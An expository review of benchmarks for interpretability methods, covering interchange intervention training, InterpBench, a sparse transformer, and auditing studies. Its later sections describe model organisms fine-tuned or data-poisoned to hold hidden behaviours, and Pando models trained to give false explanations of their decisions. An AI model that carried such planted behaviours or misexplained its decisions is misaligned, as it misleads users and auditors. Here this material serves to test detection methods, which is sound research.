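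In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues (2023) ablated class-selective units and penalised selectivity in ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet collection. Selectivity in the early and intermediate layers rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few. Ablating the selective units did more damage during those first epochs than later. In the fully trained network, it did less damage than ablating random units, except in the last group of layers, where the selective units remained important. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but starting the penalty at epoch 5 made little difference.

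Ordinary training techniques also provide some evidence. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical review, notes that dropout and batch normalisation reduce selectivity without reducing performance. However, selectivity may still affect robustness. Ranadive and colleagues report that Leavitt and Morcos later found that less selective networks coped better with natural distortions of the images, while more selective ones coped better with deliberate attacks.

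The timing result suggests that whether the network uses specialised units may depend on when the auxiliary loss is added. Ranadive and colleagues think that later layers build on selective units in earlier layers while all the layers are still learning. If so, applying the loss from the first epoch gives the rest of the network a chance to build on $S$. Adding it to a network that already does its task well might produce units that track the hypothesis but that the rest of the network doesn't use. Nobody seems to have tested this on the DeepBase benchmark.

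### Training what the units do

Neither ablation nor a selectivity penalty gives the experimenter control over how the network uses a particular unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train this directly. Their method, interchange intervention training, requires a program that does the task and has at least one named intermediate variable. The experimenter assigns some of the network's units to this variable, and training repeats four steps:

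1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations of the assigned units with those from the source.
3. Run the program on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards the program's.

The replacement in step 2 is an interchange intervention. Write $N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on base $b$ when the assigned units $U$ have their activations from source $s$, and $P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the program's output when the variable $V$ has its value from $s$. The loss is

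$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

In the parentheses network, the variable could be the nesting level and the assigned units could be $S$. The base could be `0(1`, at level 1, and the source could be `0(1(2`, at level 2. Under the later version of the grammar, the base continues with a 1 or an opening parenthesis. Given the source's level instead, the program predicts a 2 or an opening parenthesis. A unit with no outgoing weights can't produce this change however well it tracks the level, so training has to connect $S$ to the output. In an LSTM, the experimenter would also have to swap the units' memory cells, or the old level could return at the next character.

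Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that computes "A and B". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its two hidden units are

$$u_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $u_1 + u_2 - 1$ is above zero. This gives the right answer for all four inputs, although the value for (1, 1) is only 0.05. Each unit has a correlation of 0.99 with its own input, so a search by correlation would find two almost perfect detectors.

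If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0) and we swap the first unit, that unit contributes 0.45 from the source, while the second still contributes 0.5 from the base. The total is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false". In the program, the first variable is now 1 and the second is still 1, so the output should be "true". The error occurs because each unit also carries a little of the other unit's input, and the network needs both of these small contributions to pass the threshold. Across all pairs of inputs and both units there are 32 such swaps, and the network's output matches the program's on 26 of them, or 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

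A single training step on the failed swap raises the weight from $x_1$ to $u_1$ from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight from $x_2$ to $u_2$ from 0.50 to about 0.55. It also lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.95 and slightly raises the output weights. The network now outputs about 0.13 on this swap, which counts as "true", and all 32 swaps agree with the program. With the usual logistic loss, the loss on this swap falls only from 0.72 to 0.63, so perfect agreement doesn't require a loss of zero. But if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network matches the program under every such swap.

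### Does tracking lead to use anyway?

Geiger and colleagues also trained networks with a tracking loss. As in promotion with a neural stethoscope, simple classifiers predicted the program's variables from the assigned units, and training adjusted the weights of both the classifiers and the network to reduce the prediction error.

One task used a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training.

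| Training | Correct answers, test images | Swaps that match the program, training images | Swaps that match the program, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Task and tracking | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Interchange training | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training and tracking | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The tracking loss barely changed how the network used the units. Even on the training images, the gain was only about half a percentage point. Those images are the fairer comparison because a network that gets every test image wrong could hardly match the program on the test images.

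The result was different on a second task, in which the network had to follow written commands in a grid world. With new combinations of colour and shape, the tracking loss raised the share of matching swaps from 44% to 68%. Interchange training reached 71%, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. With new combinations of size and shape, the tracking loss raised the share from 36% to 46%, and interchange training raised it to 65%. An auxiliary loss on activations can therefore lead a network to use the units, but it doesn't do so reliably.

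Interchange training can also fail to generalise to new images. The results in the table include swaps between different positions in the grid, such as replacing the activations for a bottom-left digit with those for a top-right one. Without these swaps, 99.47% of swaps matched the program on training images but only 16.88% did on test images. An experimenter who uses this method to give units a causal role knows that the role holds for inputs like those in training, but has to test it on any others.

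The loss also specifies only how a swap changes the output, not which activation stands for which value. A unit could represent level 3 with any number, as long as the rest of the network uses it correctly. If the variable has no effect on the program's output, even a dead unit satisfies the loss, so interchange training alone can't make a unit track a property that the task doesn't need. Adding a tracking loss addresses both problems, and this combination gave the best results in the table.

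### When other components share the work

Interchange training swaps only the units that the experimenter assigned to a variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that the network's other components can therefore perform part of the computation unnoticed. Their example is a three-component network that should compute $3x + 2$, with only one component assigned to the program.

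Suppose the assigned component computes $2x$, a second component reads this result and adds $x$, and a third always adds 2. For $x = 1$ the total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which is correct. If the assigned component instead takes its value from $x = 5$, it supplies 10, the second component adds 5, and the total is 17. That is the correct answer for $x = 5$, so the network passes the test even though the assigned component does only two thirds of the multiplication. An inspection method that also reported the second component would be right, but scoring it against the answer key would count this as an error.

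Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss. It swaps a component $c$ that has no role in the program and penalises any departure from the correct output $y_b$ for the base:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{c \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

In the example, setting the component that adds $x$ to its value from $x = 5$ changes the total from 5 to 9, so the loss pushes that component towards having no effect. The assigned component then has to compute all of $3x$.

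The component that always adds 2 escapes the penalty because its value is the same on every input, so swapping it changes nothing. Even after strict training, the "+ 2" can therefore still come from outside the part of the network that supposedly does the whole task. Setting that component to zero would reveal this, because the total for $x = 1$ would drop from 5 to 3. Each training step also swaps only one unassigned component, so the loss doesn't directly rule out effects that appear when several change together.

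### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. A circuit is the set of components and links that carries out a task.

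For 85 of the models, the program came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer. Tracr's transformers have unusual weights, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to run the same programs. They assigned each attention head in the program to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and gave the other heads no role. The remaining model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at home, and Ben handed the keys to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Its program is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found by hand in the language model GPT-2.

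The training uses interchange, strictness and task losses. For the 16 main models, it continued until interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on validation data and no swap of an unassigned component changed the output. In a trial on four tasks, a strictness weight of half that of the other two losses worked best. A lower weight let unassigned components affect the output more often, and a higher one made the assigned components match the program less well.

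Gupta and colleagues then compared these models with others trained on the same tasks without the strictness loss, in which several components outside the circuit had a large effect on the output. With the loss, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output in at most 4% of cases in 15 of the 16 main models, and in at most 9% in the other. In 11 of the 16, swapping any component in the circuit changed the output almost every time. But one model's circuit includes a component whose swap never changed the output. A causal method could reasonably leave that component out, and would score lower for doing so.

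Training had used only swaps, so other kinds of ablation provided a further test. Replacing a component's activation with its average gave much the same result as swapping, but setting it to zero did not. In one model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Constant contributions from components outside the circuit would explain the pattern well, because averaging preserves a constant and zeroing removes it.

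Ablating every component outside the circuit at once also lowered accuracy sharply in some models, especially those that output numbers. Part of this drop comes from strict marking, which counts an error of 0.05 as wrong. For one model, 28.9% of answers were within 0.1 of the correct value and 84.1% were within 0.25.

### Which methods find the planted circuits

Because the models have known circuits, Gupta and colleagues could grade automatic methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks or selects links in the network, and its score measures how well it separates the circuit's links from the others.

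| Method | How it works | Result on the 16 main models |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Goes backwards from the output, removing links whose removal changes the output little | Best overall |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many | Clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Does the same for individual links | Worse than ACDC, but close |
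| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Uses gradients to estimate the effect of every link at once | Poor |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Smooths these estimates by combining gradients from several points | No significant difference from ACDC |

The effect size for ACDC against subnetwork probing was 0.74, which means roughly that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model would beat subnetwork probing's score on another 74% of the time. In an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, the two had performed about equally. This shows what testing on known circuits can add. However, Gupta and colleagues go too far in concluding that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, because with only 16 models a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance.

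Some of ACDC's lead may also come from how the benchmark trains its models. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100%. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing depend on those gradients, whereas ACDC changes activations and measures the effect.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later reused 16 of the models to test a new method, CircuitLasso, by counting wrong links. Its linear version made as many errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 models, and the two differed by at most one link on the rest. Missed links made up 81% of the errors for CircuitLasso, 75% for EAP with integrated gradients and 72% for plain EAP. DeepBase's ground truth is only partial, so it could not support this breakdown of errors.

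*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench models to test faithfulness, which researchers often use to judge circuits when they lack ground truth. Faithfulness measures how well the network still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The paper compares 1,680 outputs from four discovery methods on 14 tasks and finds that, even among circuits of equal size from the same method, the worse circuit can have the higher faithfulness. For ACDC on InterpBench, the rate of such misrankings was 8.4% when the ablation used activations from other inputs and 51.9% when it used zeros. This fits the explanation that components outside the circuits supply constants. Zeroing these components damages even a correct circuit, so its faithfulness may fall below that of a worse one.

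The answer key is less reliable for links than for components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that most studies test a circuit while leaving all of its components' outgoing connections in place, so the components can use connections that the discovery method never identified. InterpBench grades individual links, which is a more demanding test, but its training swaps whole heads and MLPs. Neither the interchange loss nor the strictness loss penalises an extra link between two circuit components if the outputs stay correct, so some links that the answer key marks as false could be real.

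### The price of a complete answer key

Strict training supplies much of what DeepBase's ground truth lacks. The experimenter knows the role of the assigned units, which components can change the output, and which ones cannot, apart from constants and joint effects.

The strictness loss requires a program for the whole task, because it prevents every component outside the program from influencing the output. The auxiliary loss requires only a hypothesis function for one property, and interchange training can work with a program that has a single intermediate variable. If $S$ carried only the nesting level in the parentheses network, and the other units could not affect the prediction, the network could not tell at level 2 whether closing had begun, and it would have to guess whether the next symbol was a 2, an opening parenthesis or a closing one. The experimenter would have to assign a second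 group of units to "closing has begun".

Those two variables are enough for this grammar, and the losses could be combined. The auxiliary loss would train one group of units to track the nesting level, and the interchange loss would make that group control the prediction. Another group would track whether the string began with a digit, and the strictness loss would keep that group from affecting the output. A correlation method should find both groups when given the matching hypotheses, while a causal method should return only the units that track the nesting level.

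Strict training only works for tasks that people can specify in full. This rules out translating English into German, for example, because nobody has a complete program for it. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, says InterpBench's tasks are relatively simple because people had to design the circuits by hand.

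## Whether results carry over to ordinarily trained networks

An inspection method that finds specialised units may still fail on an ordinarily trained network. The auxiliary loss trains a few chosen units to follow a property closely, which may make the property easier to find than in an ordinary network, where training can spread it over many units.

DeepBase selected between 9 units (for punctuation) and 372 units (for verbs) from the translation model, which suggests that groups of units that form without an auxiliary loss vary widely in size. A different L1 penalty would change these counts. But if they are roughly right, a benchmark with four specialised units is much closer in size to the punctuation group than to the verb group.

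A search for single units can miss a property that a network carries clearly across many units. Suppose a property is +1 or −1 equally often, and one unit's activation is three times the property plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The unit's correlation with the property is 0.95. Now suppose the property is spread over 100 units, each with an activation of 0.3 times the property plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. Averaging the 100 units gives a signal of 0.3 and noise of 0.1, so together they carry the property as clearly as the single unit did. But each unit's correlation with the property is only 0.29, so a search for units with correlations above 0.8 would find none.

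The L1 penalty is also larger for the spread-out version. The best classifier needs a coefficient of 6 on the single unit, or 0.6 on each of the 100 units, so the absolute values add up to 6 for the single-unit version and 60 for the spread-out one. A penalty that hardly affects the first classifier could set many of the second's coefficients to zero and lower its accuracy. Both methods would do well on a benchmark that used only the single-unit version.

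### How natural the InterpBench models are

Tracr, the tool that compiled most of InterpBench's programs, calculates a transformer's weights directly from a program, without training. Its users therefore know the circuit exactly, but the network is unnatural because most of its weights and activations are zero and every feature has its own direction. In natural networks, features are thought to overlap (superposition). Gupta and colleagues object that nobody can sensibly tune a circuit-finding method on networks like Tracr's. The tool's developers have tried compressing its activations, but components that were entirely zero stay zero.

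InterpBench's models learn the same programs by gradient descent, and Gupta and colleagues tested whether this makes them more realistic. One test used networks that output the fraction of symbols so far that were an x. They compared histograms of the weights in a single matrix using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical.

The other test used ACDC, the circuit-finding method that did best on InterpBench. It replaced the activation of every component that ACDC rejected with that component's average, then measured the network's accuracy. Repeating this at different ACDC thresholds gives a curve for each network, and a realistic network's curve should rise and fall with that of a naturally trained one. The correlations below are averages over five tasks.

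| Network | Divergence from natural weights | Correlation with the natural network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Interchange training only | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of trained network resemble the naturally trained network much more closely than Tracr's does. Strict training, which also stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output, produces slightly less natural networks than interchange training alone. Gupta and colleagues consider this difference too small to support any substantial claim, but they suggest that interchange-trained networks behave more like natural ones because the components outside the circuit are unrestricted.

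The tests are fairly weak. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network but leave the matrix's histogram unchanged. Removing more components usually lowers accuracy, so the accuracy curves of any two networks should correlate somewhat, and a correlation of 0.57 may mean very little similarity. The trained networks in these comparisons also had the same architecture as Tracr's, whereas the released models have additional attention heads, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about the benchmark itself.

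In all but five cases, ACDC separated the circuit's links from the others at least as well in Tracr's compiled networks as in the strictly trained ones. So a score on compiled networks probably overstates how well the method works. Nobody can extend this comparison to ordinarily trained networks, because it requires knowing the correct circuit.

The best available substitute is a circuit that people have worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues examined the one in GPT-2 for choosing the right name in sentences about two people, which is also the circuit that InterpBench's only non-Tracr model imitates. They swapped components one at a time and counted how often the output changed:

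| | Median component in the circuit | Median component outside it |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench's model | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Some GPT-2 components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. Part of the gap comes from the design, since InterpBench's model devotes a whole layer to each step of the program. The GPT-2 circuit, which researchers identified by hand, may also be incomplete. The figures exclude one GPT-2 component that changed the output 99.9% of the time, because the researchers who found the circuit had not studied it. Even so, this is the clearest evidence for the objection, because InterpBench's circuit is far more distinct than anything people have found for the same task in GPT-2, even though its weights look natural.

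### A language model with readable units

Each InterpBench model runs one short program. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead trains a small language model on children's stories and doesn't plant any particular property. It changes the architecture so that the units should become readable by themselves. Each of the model's five MLPs has 8,192 units, but for any given word all except the eight with the highest activations are set to zero, so each unit has to specialise.

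This gives an exact description of what an MLP does. If $x$ is its input and $y$ its output,

$$y = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the eight largest. Each unit has its own column in $V_{\text{out}}$, called its value vector, so the output is the sum of eight value vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation.

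Korznikov and colleagues used these vectors to compare two popular tools for undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations and expands them into a much longer list of learned features, only a few of which can be active at once. It trains to rebuild the original activations from those few. A transcoder uses the same kind of list, but it trains to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it has to imitate the calculation as well as its result. Leaving out the constant terms, the two are

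$$\hat{y}_{\text{autoencoder}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{transcoder}} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Korznikov and colleagues trained both tools on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, to match the real MLP. For each true value vector, they found the most similar learned vector and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. I estimate that 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed the number of active features or used other versions of the tools.

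The transcoder had an advantage here that it would lack in an ordinary network. Its formula is almost the same as the MLP's, so copying $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ into it would give a nearly perfect solution. The autoencoder receives only the output and must infer which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors produced it. An ordinary MLP can have any number of units on at once, so neither tool matches its form, and the transcoder's lead could be smaller.

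The transcoder's shortfall may be more useful. It predicted the MLP's output with an error of about 1%, yet its similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees between the learned vector and the true one. Some of the gap may come from units that rarely switch on and so hardly affect the error. But a tool can evidently reproduce a layer's output very well without recovering the vectors behind it, and measuring this required knowing the true vectors.

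### What "operational ground truth" covers

Korznikov and colleagues claim that their model provides "operational ground truth" in two senses. In the structural sense, the experimenter knows the value vectors and which units are active directly from the weights and architecture, without relying on any inspection method. This makes the individual unit the correct answer by definition, but the network might use several units together as one feature.

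The semantic sense is that each unit responds to a single concept people can understand. Nothing in the training guarantees this, so Korznikov and colleagues tested for it afterwards. A language model read the passages that activated a unit most strongly and wrote a description of the unit. Using only that description, it then decided which of 20 new passages activated the unit. It was right 86.6% of the time on average over 100 units, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and 50% for guessing.

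This is strong evidence that the units are easier to describe, but the check is itself an inspection method. For example, one unit in the last layer appears to detect loud noises. If another tool described it differently, the experimenter would have to inspect the unit again to tell which description was wrong. The new passages were also skewed towards strong activations, so a description could pass the check while missing what the unit does at weaker activations.

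The model is therefore good for testing whether a tool recovers vectors, but poor for testing whether it labels them correctly. DeepBase's auxiliary loss is better for testing labels, because the experimenter chooses what the specialised units should mean before training.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP, with no limit on active units, to imitate the sparse one. Each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units, which is very close to the situation in the objection. A harder test could therefore require a tool to recover the sparse units' vectors from the dense copy. But the dense copy might compute the same output in a different way, so the sparse vectors would be a less certain ground truth.

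### How the planting method changes the result

If planting makes a property easier to find, different ways of planting it should give different results. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *THE MODEL ORGANISM LOTTERY*, tested this on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some unusual behaviour. Theirs were language models of about a billion parameters, trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines in military discussions.

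The study planted behaviour rather than unit values, so the experimenter knows what each model does but not which of its units are responsible. The study therefore can't show how easily a method would find specialised units, though it does show how much a test can depend on the training recipe.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models with seven methods. Six of the methods used example conversations, documents that describe the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh put altered answer pairs into the model's original preference training, where they made up less than 2.5% of the data. This method is meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise by accident.

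A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to diagnose, so they adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Most came within six percentage points of the model from the seventh method. The models still differed greatly under inspection. One tool was the logit lens, which translates activations inside the network into probabilities for words. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it started from, and added up the probabilities of relevant words. For the submarine behaviour, the results for two of the methods were:

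| Training method | How often the model mentions submarines | Relevant words, second-to-last layer | Relevant words, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs in the original training | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Example conversations only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

In the last layer, the model trained on conversations was 20 times as easy to read as the other model, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, it was harder to read than the other model. So even the finding that one planting method makes a model easier to read than another may hold only for a particular tool and layer.

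Using a different base model sometimes changed which training methods gave the most readable models. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake behaviour, which was hard to detect in any case.

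The largest consistent effect came from distillation, in which a fresh student model trains on text written by a teacher that already has the behaviour. Activation oracles led to a correct diagnosis 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the students. The students' average was lower for every behaviour and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. Students of teachers trained on answer pairs were correctly diagnosed least often, at 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, while a student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

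An experimenter could borrow part of this design for specialised units. They could train the same hypothesis into one unit, four identical units or a group that encodes it jointly, and apply the auxiliary loss from the start or add it later. They would match the networks on how well a classifier can decode the hypothesis from $S$, then compare how often a method finds the units. Distillation wouldn't work, because the student learns from the teacher's output and may encode the property in different units. The experimenter would still know the behaviour, but not which units were specialised for it.

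### Internal tools compared with asking the model

A planted behaviour can also be easy to find without looking inside the network. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that a tool that examines a model's internals may seem to work when questioning the model would have revealed as much. They fine-tuned 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields like year and colour. Each model followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

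Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations based on irrelevant fields, and some received no training in explanation. The ground truth is again about behaviour, because Zhong and colleagues know which fields determine the answer but not which hidden units represent them.

To compare the tools, they gave another language model ten of the fine-tuned model's decisions, plus the output of one tool on the same ten cases. It had to work out the rule, and a further model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The percentages of correct predictions were:

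| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

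Only the gradient method and relevance patching clearly helped. The gradient method measures how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching is a related way to trace the decision back to the input. When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked better than any internal tool.

A gain of three to five points is modest. A simple search for decision trees that fit the ten examples, without internal access, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The search relies on knowing that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor normally wouldn't know, but it shows how much of the gain is available from the decisions alone. The tools did better at identifying the relevant fields, where relevance patching without explanation training raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Finding the exact thresholds in the tree remained difficult.

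Zhong and colleagues also used 80 of the car models to examine what each tool's scores reflected. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19% in gradient scores, but only 2% in logit-lens scores. Almost half of the variation in logit-lens scores came from which field was being scored. The logit lens was detecting information that the network represented, whether or not the decision depended on it.

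### When failure in an easy case is informative

Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench, and Zhong and colleagues defend Pando, against the objection that planted tests are unrealistic. Both argue that a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to work on a harder one, even though success on the easy case may not carry over.

This argument holds if the planted case really is easier for the method being tested. Suppose a method fails to find the specialised units in any of 20 independently trained networks. With 95% confidence, its success rate on such networks is below 14%, and so is its rate on natural networks if they are at least as hard for it. If it had found the units in all 20, its success rate on planted networks would be above 86% with the same confidence, but its rate on natural networks could still be as low as zero.

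The assumption has to hold for each method separately, and a small or simple network isn't necessarily easier for every one. The small gradients in InterpBench's models may explain why plain edge attribution patching did poorly there, but on Pando's models, gradient-based tools were the only ones that clearly helped. These results don't contradict each other, because the tools and tasks differ, but a poor score on InterpBench is weak evidence that gradient-based methods would fail elsewhere.

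Pando may have a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Zhong and colleagues used a ready-made set from 2024, trained before fine-tuning planted the decision trees in the models. If fine-tuning created new features, these autoencoders would miss them, but they might more easily detect a rule that the model had learned in its original training. Training new autoencoders on the fine-tuned models would test this.

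A method's failure also means little if the answer key is wrong or the comparison units carry the same property, as may have happened with DeepBase's nesting-level hypotheses. The experimenter therefore needs a positive control, meaning separate evidence that the information is present in a form the method should be able to use. In Pando, the positive control is relevance patching, which identified the relevant fields in the same models and on the same inputs, so missing information does not explain why the logit lens failed.

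Specialised units allow a very direct positive control. Suppose all four units in $S$ have a correlation of 0.95 with the parenthesis hypothesis on new strings, while none of the other twelve exceeds 0.2. A method meant to find units that track a property has failed if it returns none of the four, since anyone with the list can verify the signal. Spreading the same signal over 100 units would only make each unit harder to detect. A method that reads groups of units would need a different control, such as a classifier that recovers the hypothesis from the group when the method under test does not.
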